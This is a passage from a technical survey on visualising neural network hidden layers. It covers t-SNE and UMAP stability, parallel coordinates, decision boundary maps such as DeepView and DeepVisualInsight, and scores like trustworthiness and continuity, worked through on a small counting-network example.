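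An example in Distill uses points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop tied in three dimensions. Of five runs at a perplexity of 2, two gave a circle and three cut the loop in different places. Neighbouring points on either side of a cut ended up far apart only because dots on the map had become stuck. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotation and reflection. Stopping a run too early causes other problems, such as clusters pinched into lines or single points.

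Many programs now start from an informative layout instead of a random one. UMAP normally starts with a spectral layout computed from the network of links. Böhm and colleagues usually started all their methods from the first two principal components. They argue that starting with weak repulsion helps to preserve the overall arrangement, and that this explains why UMAP benefits from its spectral start. McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP arguably preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE, but any such advantage may come partly from the starting layout.

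Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but no more accurate. We have to change the seed and compare several maps to learn which features depend on the starting positions of the points. If two clusters are side by side in one run and on opposite sides in the next, their relative position means little.

### New inputs

PCA calculates a new input's position from stored means and weights. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (Webb, Lei and colleagues, 2018) describes t-SNE as a non-parametric mapping, which means that it finds a position for each input it is given but no rule for placing a new one. Running t-SNE again with the new input included can move every dot, because the new input also changes the other inputs' probabilities.

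One solution is to fix the old dots in place and move only the new dot until its loss is lowest. This keeps the picture stable, but the new dot is placed on a map that was made without it. Suppose a fault in the counting network produces 0010. Its nearest activation vector is 0000, at distance 1, so the new dot would probably land beside an even input, even though the network's output for 0010 is 1, the answer for odd inputs. The fault would not show on the map, since every normal step along the path also has length 1.

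Another solution is to train a second neural network that takes an activation vector and returns a position on the map. This network gives a new input a definite position without moving the existing points. But it was trained only on old inputs, so its position for a very unusual one may be unreliable. Van der Maaten and Hinton planned such a version of t-SNE in 2008. Ghojogh and colleagues describe a parametric UMAP of this kind, as well as a progressive UMAP for data that arrive in a stream.

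If the new inputs are already available, the simplest approach is to include them in the map from the start and colour them differently.

### Successive layers and epochs

Maps made separately for different layers or epochs are hard to compare. Rotating or flipping a map doesn't change the value of the function that t-SNE minimises, so the sevens may be at the top in one epoch and at the bottom in the next. A program can correct this by rotating or flipping one map to fit the other. But two runs may also stop in different local minima, with the clusters arranged in a different order, which rotating or flipping can't correct.

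Using the same starting conditions for each map helps a little. Webb and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two types of white blood cell, flattened each layer's activations into vectors, and mapped every layer with UMAP using the same random seed. One group of cells was already fairly separate in the first layer, and the two types were well separated from the seventh layer on. But this method doesn't keep a dot in place from one map to the next, so the same seed can still produce a different arrangement when the activations differ.

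A stronger remedy is to compute all the maps together and penalise unnecessary movement. According to Cantareira and colleagues, Dynamic t-SNE does this by pulling together the dots for the same input in successive maps, but distances between its clusters are as unreliable as in ordinary t-SNE. Their own first method instead minimised stress, keeping distances within each map close to those in hidden space and to the average over all the maps. They later gave it up because minimising stress shows small neighbourhoods poorly.

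The replacement appears in Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*. For each map, it minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,C_{\text{UMAP}}+\lambda\gamma\,C_{\text{alignment}},$$

where $C_{\text{UMAP}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $C_{\text{alignment}}$ is half the average distance between an input's dot and the mean position of its dots in all the maps. The program sets the scaling factor $\gamma$ automatically. The user chooses $\lambda$, which was 0.1 in all their experiments. Because layers differ in size, the program first divides the activations by their average length.

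They used this method on a network with four hidden layers of 256 nodes that classified MNIST digits. The maps showed the last hidden layer before training and after 1, 3 and 20 epochs, and the dots moved outwards from the centre to form groups. They also drew each input's path through the four maps and summarised the paths as a field of arrows. One image moved against the general flow. It went from near the middle to a group of twos after one epoch, to a group of ones after three, and finally to a group of sevens. If the maps had been made separately, a user could not have told whether the image had changed groups or the groups had moved.

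The penalty can also hide changes or create false continuity. If an input moves a long way between two epochs, the penalty pulls its two dots towards their average position, so the movement looks smaller than it was. An untrained network may look better organised than it is because its map has to resemble the later ones. Cantareira and colleagues warn users not to mistake such effects for patterns in the data.

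In earlier experiments by Cantareira and colleagues, the digits were already well separated in the map of an untrained network. The researchers attributed this mainly to the digits themselves, which can remain separate even after multiplication by random weights, and reported similar behaviour with very small values of $\lambda$. In their printed formula for that method, however, $\lambda$ is the weight on the stress, so a small value makes the alignment stronger, and the alignment may have contributed to the separation. A clearer test would be to map the untrained network alone, without alignment, and see whether the digits still separate.

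## What do parallel coordinates keep, and when do they become unreadable?

A parallel-coordinates plot gives every node its own vertical axis and draws each input as a zigzag line that crosses each axis at the height of that node's activation. Unlike t-SNE or UMAP, it needs no fitting. Stepney (2019), in *Visualising high-dimensional state spaces with "Tuple Plots"*, draws the point $(p_1,\dots,p_N)$ as the marks $(1,p_1),(2,p_2),\dots,(N,p_N)$, joined by straight lines. Parallel axes date from the nineteenth century, and Alfred Inselberg developed them into a general method for many-dimensional data in 1985.

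### One line for each input

The activation vectors of the four-bit counting network give five different lines:

| Activation vector | Line over the axes $h_1$ to $h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Flat along the bottom | 0 |
| 1000 | Falls between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 |
| 1100 | Falls between $h_2$ and $h_3$ | 0 |
| 1110 | Falls between $h_3$ and $h_4$ | 1 |
| 1111 | Flat along the top | 0 |

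A reader can still find all four values of each vector here, whereas a flat projection discards two directions. Some lines overlap. For example, 1100, 1110 and 1111 share the stretch along the top from $h_1$ to $h_2$. The reader can still tell the lines apart because each has a stretch that no other line covers.

The faulty vector 0010, which landed exactly on 1000 in the zigzag projection, is easy to notice in this plot because its line rises from $h_2$ to $h_3$, and normal lines never rise. But the plot alone doesn't show which vector caused the rise. Every line crosses each axis at one of only two heights, so a reader can't tell which segment on the left continues into which on the right. The rise could equally belong to 0011, 1010 or 1011. Giving the new input its own colour lets the reader follow its line across the plot. With continuous activations, lines rarely cross an axis at exactly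 the same height, but on a crowded screen they often come within a pixel of each other.

Similarity between inputs is harder to see in parallel coordinates than in a scatter plot. The squared distance between two inputs is the sum of their squared differences on all the axes, and readers can't add up hundreds of these by eye.

### Patterns between two axes

Suppose that two neighbouring nodes have activations $x$ and $y$, and that $y=mx+b$ for every input. On an ordinary graph, the inputs would lie along a straight line. If we put the parallel axes at horizontal positions 0 and 1, an input's line runs from height $x$ to height $mx+b$. At position $t$, its height is

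$$(1-t)x+t(mx+b)=x\,\big(1-t(1-m)\big)+tb.$$

At $t=1/(1-m)$, the term with $x$ vanishes, so all the lines pass through the same point (if we extend them far enough):

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m},\ \frac{b}{1-m}\right).$$

The position of this point depends on the slope:

| Slope $m$ | Meeting point of the lines |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Between the axes, and exactly halfway if $m=-1$ |
| 0 | On the second axis |
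| Between 0 and 1 | To the right of the second axis |
| 1 | None, because the lines are parallel |
| Above 1 | To the left of the first axis |

If one node is on exactly when the other is off, the slope is −1 and the lines form an X. If two nodes always have the same activation, the lines are horizontal.

Most programs stretch each axis so that its lowest value is at the bottom and its highest at the top. Tilouche, Partovi Nia and Bassetto (2019) point out in *Parallel Coordinate Order for High-Dimensional Data* that every positive slope then gives parallel lines. The reader can see that the two nodes rise together, but not how much one rises for a given change in the other. Turning an axis upside down changes an X into parallel lines, so the number of crossings depends partly on which way up the program draws each axis. Tilouche and colleagues add that different functions can produce confusingly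 similar shapes, although two dependent variables leave some visible pattern.

### Pairs of nodes that are not neighbours

These patterns appear only between neighbouring axes. With $n$ nodes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and one plot shows $n-1$ of them, so a user needs at least $n/2$ plots to see them all, and $n/2$ are enough when $n$ is even. Two plots cover the counting network, one in the order $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ and the other in the order $h_3,h_1,h_4,h_2$. A layer of 512 nodes has 130,816 pairs and needs 256 plots. The University of Stuttgart group's research page *Parallel Coordinates* shows such a set of plots, called a parallel-coordinates matrix, for six properties of cars.

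The order of the axes also affects how much a reader can recover from overlapping lines. In the order $h_3,h_1,h_4,h_2$, the segments of the counting network's five lines can be combined to form eight different vectors, three of which the network never produces. If a fault produced one of these, 0100, its line would lie entirely on top of segments already in the picture. In the original order, the fault would be visible because the line would rise from $h_1$ to $h_2$, which none of the five lines does.

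### Choosing the order of the axes

Four axes have 24 possible orders, and Stepney draws all of them for a dataset of iris flowers. Twelve axes have about 479 million, so a program has to choose the order. Tilouche and colleagues score each pair of variables and look for the order that gives neighbouring pairs the highest total score. Users can choose a score that measures how strongly two variables depend on each other or how well they separate clusters.

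In a test on 4,898 white wines with twelve attributes each, an exact search took about 17 seconds. A greedy method took one second and put many of the same attributes side by side. It starts with the highest-scoring pair, then repeatedly adds the remaining attribute that best matches the last one.

The shortcut would work badly on the counting network. It would start with $h_2$ and $h_3$, add $h_4$ and finish with $h_1$. This would put the two least related nodes, $h_4$ and $h_1$, side by side and $h_1$ and $h_2$ at opposite ends. Allowing the program to add axes at either end would restore the counting order.

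An automatic order can also hide relationships that its score does not measure. If $x$ is spread evenly around zero, its correlation with $x^2$ is zero even though $x$ determines $x^2$, so ordering the axes by correlation may separate them. Some programs also leave out axes. Tilouche and colleagues drew only 50 of 2,030 genetic measurements in their second example. Choosing the axes that best separate known groups can produce separation by chance, as LDA can.

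### Too many lines

Lines in a plot of a large dataset cover one another whatever the order of the axes. *Pargnostics*, which proposes measures of such effects, treats this overlap as a loss of information caused by limited screen resolution. Several methods can make a crowded plot readable, but each hides some information.

The simplest is brushing, in which the user marks a range on an axis and the program highlights the lines that pass through it. Brushing the top of the $h_2$ axis in the counting network would highlight eleven inputs and show that $h_1$ is on for all of them. With continuous activations, however, an input just outside the range fades into the background along with inputs that are nothing like the selected ones.

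Bundling replaces the straight lines with curves and pulls the curves of each class together midway between the axes. The values on the axes stay correct, so a reader can still follow a class across the plot. But the crossing points no longer show the slope, and the gaps between bundles come from the drawing method, so even classes assigned at random would form neat bundles.

A density plot shows how many lines pass through each area instead of drawing them separately. The Stuttgart page compares the two on a CT scan of a tooth. The ordinary plot had a dense region and a striking peak that were only artefacts of how the scan was sampled, and neither appeared in the density version. The density version also removed sparse samples that were probably background noise. Losing sparse samples would be a problem when looking for a network's rare failures, since the few unusual lines may be the important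 ones. Drawing those lines individually on top of the density plot would be safer.

In *PaCoNet*, Poonam, Kniesel and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recover the lines from pictures of 600 by 300 pixels, which gives some idea of how much information survives in a crowded image. The system separated the categories by colour, repaired the broken lines and then detected each one. On 1,000 artificial test plots, its error in the number of lines was about 40% lower than that of GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, but its best score for placing the lines correctly was only 68 out of 100. Part of the shortfall may come from the system itself, but a person looking at the same images would also have trouble reading exact values.

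### Words as axes

When researchers plot neural networks in parallel coordinates, the axes do not always stand for hidden nodes. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a program for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update their hidden activity after each word. Each axis stands for a position in the text, so the text fixes the order of the axes. Each line shows how one hidden node's activation changes as the network reads.

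An early prototype used a grid of colours, with a row for each node. Strobelt and colleagues replaced it with parallel coordinates because height is easier to read than colour, and because the grid drew attention to nodes in neighbouring rows, although the order of the rows is arbitrary. They found brushing on the axes cumbersome, so in the final version the user selects words instead.

Suppose a user selects the phrase "a little prince" and sets a threshold of 0.3. The program finds the nodes whose activation is at least 0.3 for all three words. The user can also require that these nodes be below the threshold for the word before or after the phrase. The program then searches the whole dataset for other passages that switch on many of the same nodes and lists the 50 best matches. This rule treats a strongly negative activation as off, even though the network may rely on it.

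The program worked well on an artificial language of nested brackets. Most of the lines moved at the brackets, and several nodes were on only at the fourth level of nesting. Strobelt and colleagues then studied a network trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected a noun phrase, almost all the matches were noun phrases too. This suggested that the network distinguished types of phrase, but the program could not confirm it, so they separately used PCA to plot the patterns of active nodes for all the labelled phrases. Noun phrases and verb phrases separated in the plot, although nobody had trained the network to distinguish them.

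When the input was text, single nodes rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. In a network trained on chord sequences from pop songs, some single nodes switched on at the start of a familiar progression and stayed on until it ended. A researcher predicting protein binding sites in DNA used the program to find faults in a network. One layer used very few of its nodes, and another showed the effects of a badly aligned earlier layer.

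Strobelt and colleagues report that the full plot becomes hard to read above 500 nodes. They tried reducing the number of lines automatically, but this made the results harder to interpret because users lost the connection to the original data. With a large network, users therefore rely mostly on selecting words, so what they find depends on which phrases they think to try.

### Data variables as axes

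*Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (Knittel, Lalama and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to explain a dataset. In its parallel coordinates plot, each axis is a variable, such as a car's weight, and each line is one row of the data, such as one car. The hidden nodes do not appear in the plot, but they determine which rows it shows and the order of the axes.

The user first chooses a target variable, such as horsepower, and trains a network with one hidden layer to predict it. Each hidden node that pushes the prediction up gets its own plot, which contains only the rows for which the node contributes strongly to a high prediction. The axes are ordered by importance. For variables that activate the node, importance is the input weight multiplied by the variable's average value in those rows.

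Knittel and colleagues made the plots easier to read by adding a training penalty for nodes that push the output up when the target is low. If the target is high only when exactly one of two variables is high, an ordinary network could solve the problem in the same way as the two-node XOR network, but the plot for its first node would mix the two cases that produce a high target. With the penalty, the network tends to use one node for each case. The resulting plots are clearer, but they are weak evidence about how an ordinary network would solve the problem, because this network was trained to produce readable plots.

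In one test, Knittel and colleagues used a survey of 4,913 American voters with 67 variables. A hidden node led them to a group of women who met several conditions, including being concerned about climate change but expecting the Trump administration's trade policies to help the economy. The group did not form a cluster in PCA, t-SNE or UMAP pictures of the same data. In this group, 84% said they had voted for Trump in 2016, compared with 30% of the other respondents. This difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because they found the group and measured its votes in the same survey. They note that generalising from such a finding still requires separate statistical tests.

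One engineer from a maker of chip-testing equipment gave feedback on an early version. He expected it to help his colleagues but thought it would take time to learn.

### Input features as axes

A set of linear formulas can also describe a network with rectified linear nodes exactly. Each node is either off or passes its total on unchanged. As long as no node switches on or off, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) worked out these weights for every on–off pattern that occurs in the training data. In their plots, each axis is an input feature and each line shows the weights that apply in one region of the input space.

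A rectified linear version of XOR shows how to read such a plot. It has two nodes, $h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$, and its output is $h_1-2h_2$. When the sum of the inputs is between 0 and 1, only the first node is on, and both inputs have a weight of 1. When the sum is above 1, both nodes are on, and both inputs have a weight of −1. The plot shows these two cases as flat lines at 1 and −1. Raising an input raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second.

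Sudjianto and colleagues suggest reading larger plots in the same way. If a feature's weights are mostly large and have the same sign, the feature is important and pushes the output in a consistent direction. If the signs are mixed, its effect is curved or depends on other features. They also suggest dropping a feature whose weights are all near zero, though this only makes sense if the features are on similar scales.

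A trained network can have almost as many regions as training examples. One of Sudjianto and colleagues' networks, which assessed credit risk from 35 features, had 7,423 regions for roughly 7,900 training examples. In 98.2% of these regions, all the examples had the same outcome, and many regions must have held only one example. Sudjianto and colleagues regard such single-outcome regions as a sign of overfitting and leave them out of the plot. Each omitted region holds at least one example, so the remaining regions can contain at most about 8% of the training examples. The plot may be accurate for those examples, but a reader could easily mistake it for a summary of the whole network.

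### How well people read the plots

Johansson and Forsell, in *Evaluation of Parallel Coordinates*, reviewed the user studies published up to 2015 and found only 23. Several of them compared parallel coordinates with other methods or tested ways of improving them:

| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the strength of a correlation | 25 | With scatterplots, people could tell apart twice as many levels. With parallel coordinates, they often overestimated negative correlations |
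| Judging the strength of a correlation | 1,687 | Scatterplots were better overall |
| Reading values | 18 | Errors in parallel coordinates rose sharply with more dimensions and denser data, but stayed stable in scatterplots |
| Counting clusters | 20 | Colour, blending, curves and animation did not help significantly. Adding scatterplots between the axes did |
| Answering questions about cars | 16 programmers | They were 43% faster than with SQL, a database language they knew well |

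The evidence for bundling is more favourable. *Evaluation of a Bundling Technique for Parallel Coordinates* (2011) gave a short tutorial to people with little or no experience of either kind of plot. According to Johansson and Forsell, its 14 participants judged correlations equally well with straight lines and bundles, and bundles worked well for identifying clusters. In a later experiment with a different bundling method, people judged correlations more accurately with bundles and were better at following a group of lines across several axes.

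Parallel coordinates do better when a task involves many variables at once. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment where people compared the distances between three marked points. Scatterplots worked well in two dimensions, but people did significantly better with parallel coordinates when there were more dimensions, up to eight. Results are mixed for reading single values. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) reports a comparison in which parallel coordinates were more accurate than a table or a grid of scatterplots. This does not necessarily contradict the 18-person study, since errors in that study grew as the plots became more crowded.

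None of the studies in Johansson and Forsell's review used activations from a neural network, and eight dimensions are far fewer than a typical hidden layer has. The results on correlation should still apply to hidden nodes, because judging correlation involves only two axes at a time. A user could look through the lines for pairs of nodes that seem related, then draw a scatterplot of each pair to judge the strength of the relationship.

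## How can a network's decision regions be drawn on a map?

A scatterplot of hidden activity shows only the inputs that someone has run through the network, so a user has to guess where between two classes the network switches from one to the other. A decision map colours every pixel with the class that the network would assign there. This requires an inverse projection, a rule that turns any position on the plane back into a list of numbers the network can process.

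### Building the map

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Project the dataset onto the plane, for example with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP.
2. Fit an inverse projection, so that each dot leads back as closely as possible to the vector it came from.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the plane and use the inverse projection to compute a vector for each pixel.
4. Run the network on these vectors and colour each pixel by the predicted class, with a weaker colour where the network is less confident.

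The inverse projection can map each pixel to an input, such as an image, or to an activation vector in a hidden layer. Mapping to inputs requires running the whole network for every pixel. Mapping to a hidden layer requires running only the layers after that layer, but some pixels may map to activation vectors that no input could produce.

The second step matters a great deal, as the PCA plot of the four-bit counting network shows. The simplest inverse starts from the mean activation vector and moves along the first two components by the pixel's two scores. At a pixel whose second score is $s$, the network's output is then $0.5-0.89s$. If we count outputs above 0.5 as odd, the map has a single horizontal boundary, with the odd region below it:

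| Activation vector | Network's output | Output at its dot on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1110 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1111 | 0 | 0.9 |

The map puts 0000 and 1111 deep inside the odd region, although the network classifies both correctly. A more flexible inverse could return the right vector at all five dots, making the map's colours there correct. Between the dots there are no known vectors to check the inverse against, so two inverses that fit the dots equally well can give different maps.

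### Decision boundary maps

In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) map the pixels of a decision boundary map back to input space. Their method works with any classifier and any projection. Each pixel can represent several inputs, and the strength of its colour shows how much their predicted classes agree.

Rodrigues and colleagues tested 28 projections on images of T-shirts and ankle boots, using four types of classifier that were all almost perfectly accurate. A flat boundary can separate these two classes, so a good map should show two solid regions with a simple border. Some projections gave jagged or broken regions instead, which a user would have blamed on the classifier. The researchers judged the maps by eye and chose five projections as the best, including metric MDS, t-SNE and UMAP.

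With all ten classes of clothing, even these five produced small islands of one colour inside another. An island can mean that the classifier treats some similar images differently, or only that the projection put a dot among images unlike it. To remove the second kind, Rodrigues and colleagues compared each dot's neighbours on the plane with its neighbours in the data and deleted the worst-placed 15 to 20% of dots. The regions kept their overall shape and had fewer islands. But a rare input with no similar inputs in the data is also hard to place, so this filter could delete the cases a user is looking for.

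In *SDBM*, Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2022) describe the original method as slow, noisy and sensitive to its settings. Their supervised version trains one neural network to project in both directions. It is faster and gives cleaner regions, but the user can no longer choose the projection.

The same group later examined how the maps change when the classifier changes slightly, in *Stability Analysis of Supervised Decision Boundary Maps* (2023). Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, summarise the result as showing that both versions are quite robust. The maps are stable partly because the positions of the dots depend on the data and not on the classifier. This stability doesn't show that the map includes the boundaries that matter.

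### DeepView

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, also lead back to input space, but they let the network influence where the dots go. Their distance between two inputs follows the straight line from one to the other in small steps $p_0,\dots,p_n$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{JS}}\big(f(p_{i-1}),f(p_i)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert p_{i-1}-p_i\rVert\Big].$$

The first term measures how much the network's class probabilities $f$ change during a step, and the second is the ordinary length of the step. Two similar images on opposite sides of a boundary therefore end up further apart. UMAP then draws the map from these distances. For the inverse, DeepView averages learned reference images, giving the most weight to those nearest on the map.

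Schulz and colleagues predicted the network's answer for each of 300 CIFAR-10 photographs from the five nearest dots on the map. The predictions were correct for 18.3% of the images with ordinary distances between pixel values, and for 96.3% with the new distance. Much of the improvement comes from the new distance already using the network's answers.

A better test of the map is to send an image to its dot, take it back through the inverse and check whether the network still assigns the same class:

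| Dataset | Images used to fit the inverse | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.6% | 95.0% |

The second column is more relevant to the space between the dots. But even these images are real, so the figures are weak evidence about large empty areas of the map.

The inverse also lets a user see the image behind any pixel. Schulz and colleagues altered a photograph of a ship until the network classified it as a car, and the altered image landed in a small car region surrounded by ships. Images from several positions around it all looked like ships, while the predicted class changed from ship to car and back. In another test, they trained a network on poisoned data so that a small pattern would make it classify bags as trousers. On the map, some trousers lay unexpectedly close to the bags, and images from that area showed bags with the pattern in one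 corner. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the fault themselves.

DeepView needs the distance between every pair of inputs, so ten times as many inputs take about a hundred times as long. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) builds on DeepView for language models that encode text as vectors.

### DeepVisualInsight

*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) draws a decision map for each epoch to follow a network through training. Its inverse projection takes points on the map back to the last hidden layer of the image classifier ResNet18, which has 512 nodes. The coloured regions show how the output layer divides this hidden space, and the dots show where the earlier layers place the inputs.

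For each epoch, the method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation vector to two numbers and then reconstructs it. Training gives more weight to errors in nodes that strongly affect the two highest outputs, because those outputs determine the class and the boundary. The training data also include artificial boundary cases, made by blending two images from different classes and adjusting the proportions until the network scores the two classes about equally. To keep successive maps alike, each autoencoder starts from the previous one's weights, and a penalty limits how much they change.

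Yang and colleagues measured stability by correlating the share of neighbours that an input keeps in hidden space from one epoch to the next with the distance its dot moves. A strongly negative correlation is best because it means that dots move mainly when their neighbours change. On CIFAR-10 test images the correlation was −0.50, compared with −0.45 for a version of UMAP that also reused earlier weights. The advantage was smaller still on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A correlation of −0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in movement, so the path of a single dot is weak evidence of how its neighbours changed.

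With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, DeepVisualInsight took 20 seconds to prepare and DeepView took 1,305. Yang and colleagues also report that DeepView hardly preserved the network's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.5% its developers found. The two groups used different networks and numbers of images, and each was testing its own method.

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) later compared decision boundary maps, their supervised version and DeepView in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*. They found that none was best on every measure. They recommend decision boundary maps if the projection is already fixed, and advise against DeepView if the dataset is large or smooth regions are important.

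### A surface in a larger space

The inverse projection gives one vector for each position on the plane, so together the vectors form a two-dimensional surface in a space with hundreds of dimensions. All these maps leave out the network's behaviour off that surface, and better fitting can't change this.

Wang and Telea showed this with a dataset of iris flowers, reduced to three measurements so that they could draw the whole space. They trained six classifiers and drew each one's true boundary together with the sheet behind each map. The boundary on a map was the line where the sheet cut through the true boundary. This line usually showed correctly whether a classifier's boundary was smooth or jagged. But one classifier, a decision tree, had two separate regions for the same class, and only one of the three mapping methods showed both.

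For data with more dimensions, they estimated the intrinsic dimension before and after a trip to the plane and back. Their estimate was the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance among each point's 120 nearest neighbours:

| Dataset | Original data | Decision boundary maps | Supervised version | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters, 100 dimensions | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
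| Phone sensor readings, 561 dimensions | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST, 784 dimensions | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The limit also applies to DeepView, despite its higher values. Its sheet is more crumpled because it passes closer to the data, and when Wang and Telea zoomed in on two of the areas with high values, the estimate fell to about 2.

Wang and Telea point out that a map that starts from a plane doesn't have to produce only a surface. Mathematicians have known since 1890 of curves that wind so tightly that they fill a whole square, and an inverse projection could in principle do something similar. The existing ones don't, and such a map would be of little use anyway if neighbouring pixels stood for very different inputs.

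Distances to a boundary on the map are therefore unreliable. On the PCA map of the counting network, the pixel under the dot for 0000 is 0.45 from the boundary, but in hidden space the vector for that pixel is 0.2 from the boundary, because the shortest route leaves the sheet. The difference can be much larger in a layer of 1,000 nodes. If a flat sheet has no particular relation to a flat boundary, the shortest route within the sheet is typically about 22 times as long as the shortest route overall. Real projections follow the differences between classes to some extent, so the ratio should usually be smaller.

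Rodrigues and colleagues saw the same problem in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The map had large solid regions, but a very small change to the pixel values of almost any image would change its predicted class. They suggest estimating the true distance from each pixel of the map to the nearest decision boundary, and brightening the pixels that are close to one. They prefer to estimate this distance by finding the nearest real input with a different predicted class, then finding where the prediction changes along the line between the two. This can only overestimate the distance, because a closer boundary may lie in a direction where there are no data.

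### Moving the surface

As a remedy, Wang and Telea propose either placing the sheet near the boundaries or letting users move it. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It trains an encoder to describe in 16 numbers what the projection has lost about each input. A second network is trained to predict the input's map position from these numbers, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail, so that the numbers don't repeat what the map already shows. The inverse projection then uses both the position and the 16 numbers.

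To move the sheet, the user picks a place on the map and a target input. A slider shifts the 16 numbers at that place towards the target's, and shifts those at nearby pixels less. In the main demonstration, this makes a picture of a frowning dog smile. On a decision map, a user could check whether a boundary stays in place as the sheet moves. Each setting still gives only one sheet, and because the inverse takes 2 + 16 numbers as input, its outputs can vary in at most 18 dimensions.

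Other recent work improves the maps without removing the limit. In *MultiInv*, Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025) invert MDS by multilateration, which finds a position from its distances to known points, as satellite navigation does. The method has few settings and is easier to interpret than a trained network. *ShapDBM* (2026) aims for better-separated regions by projecting Shapley values, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, but its inverse still maps to input space. In a follow-up study, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea found that smoother sheets fit the data less closely.

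### When the colours are exact

For a network with a single output node, we can draw the last hidden layer without an inverse projection. In *Visualization of the Feature Space of Neural Networks*, Aláiz, Fernández and Dorronsoro (2020) use the output node's weights as the first axis and find the second by applying PCA to the remaining variation. Activation vectors at the same position along the first axis then give the same output, so each pixel has one correct colour. The three authors prove that a linear projection has this property only if the direction of the output weights lies in the plane. The zigzag projection of the counting network meets this condition because its vertical axis is the output itself. This is why 0010 appeared among the odd inputs, in line with the network's output for it.

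Aláiz and colleagues tried the method on a network that distinguished the digits 4 and 9, after adding three images of the digit 1 to the nines. The three images appeared together at the lower edge of the nines, so the second axis showed a difference that was irrelevant to the output.

The method doesn't extend far beyond two classes. Three classes need two exact directions, which take up both axes of the map, and ten classes need up to nine. For two classes, the map also shows the distance to the boundary correctly, because its first axis is perpendicular to the boundary. But this distance is measured in hidden space, where a small change to the input can move an activation vector a long way.

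## How can one tell whether a pattern in the picture is also in the network?

A pattern on the screen may come from the hidden activity, from the drawing method or from chance. The PCA plot of the four-bit counting network, for example, seems to show three groups, because 0000 lies close to 1000, 1110 lies close to 1111, and 1100 lies alone between the two pairs. These groups do not exist in hidden space, where each of the five activation vectors is exactly 1 away from the next. We can check this by hand for five vectors, but for a layer of 1,000 nodes a user needs scores that compare the picture with hidden space, and experiments that would make a false pattern disappear.

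### Scores for a whole picture

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours. For $n$ inputs and a neighbourhood of $k$ dots, it is

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}(r_{ij}-k).$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of false neighbours of input $i$, which are among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the picture but not in hidden space. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the input nearest to $i$ in hidden space, 2 if it is second nearest, and so on. A false neighbour therefore lowers the score only slightly if it is just outside the $k$ nearest in hidden space, and much more if it is far away there. The factor in front keeps the score between 0 and 1.

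Continuity penalises missing neighbours in the same way:

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in V_k(i)}(\hat r_{ij}-k).$$

This time $V_k(i)$ holds the inputs that are among the $k$ nearest in hidden space but not in the picture, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is the rank in the picture. According to *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023), trustworthiness is particularly important for small neighbourhoods.

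The twelve hours on a clock face show why we need both scores, calculated here with two neighbours. If we cut the rim between 12 and 1 and straighten it, trustworthiness is still 0.99, but continuity falls to 0.91. If we squash the rim onto a vertical line instead, continuity is 0.94, but trustworthiness falls to 0.79.

Neighbourhood hit is the average share of a dot's nearest neighbours that belong to its own class:

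$$NH(k)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i\big|\{\,j\in N_k(i): c_j=c_i\,\}\big|,$$

where $N_k(i)$ holds the $k$ dots nearest to $i$ in the picture and $c_i$ is the class of $i$. The formula makes no use of hidden space, so neighbourhood hit cannot detect distortion of any kind. It only measures how well the picture separates the classes.

For the counting network's five activation vectors and one neighbour each, with ties settled in the picture's favour, the scores are:

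| Picture | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA plot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LDA line | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |

The PCA plot has perfect trustworthiness and continuity scores despite its three false groups, because both scores depend only on the order of each vector's neighbours, which the plot preserves. Its neighbourhood hit of 0 correctly reflects the hidden space, where each vector's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer. LDA gets a perfect neighbourhood hit by plotting vectors that are far apart in hidden space on top of one another.

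*Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) points out that researchers usually compare the picture with the measured data, including its noise, and argues for comparing it with the underlying signal instead. Otherwise, a picture can score well by reproducing the noise. However, the signal is known only in simulations.

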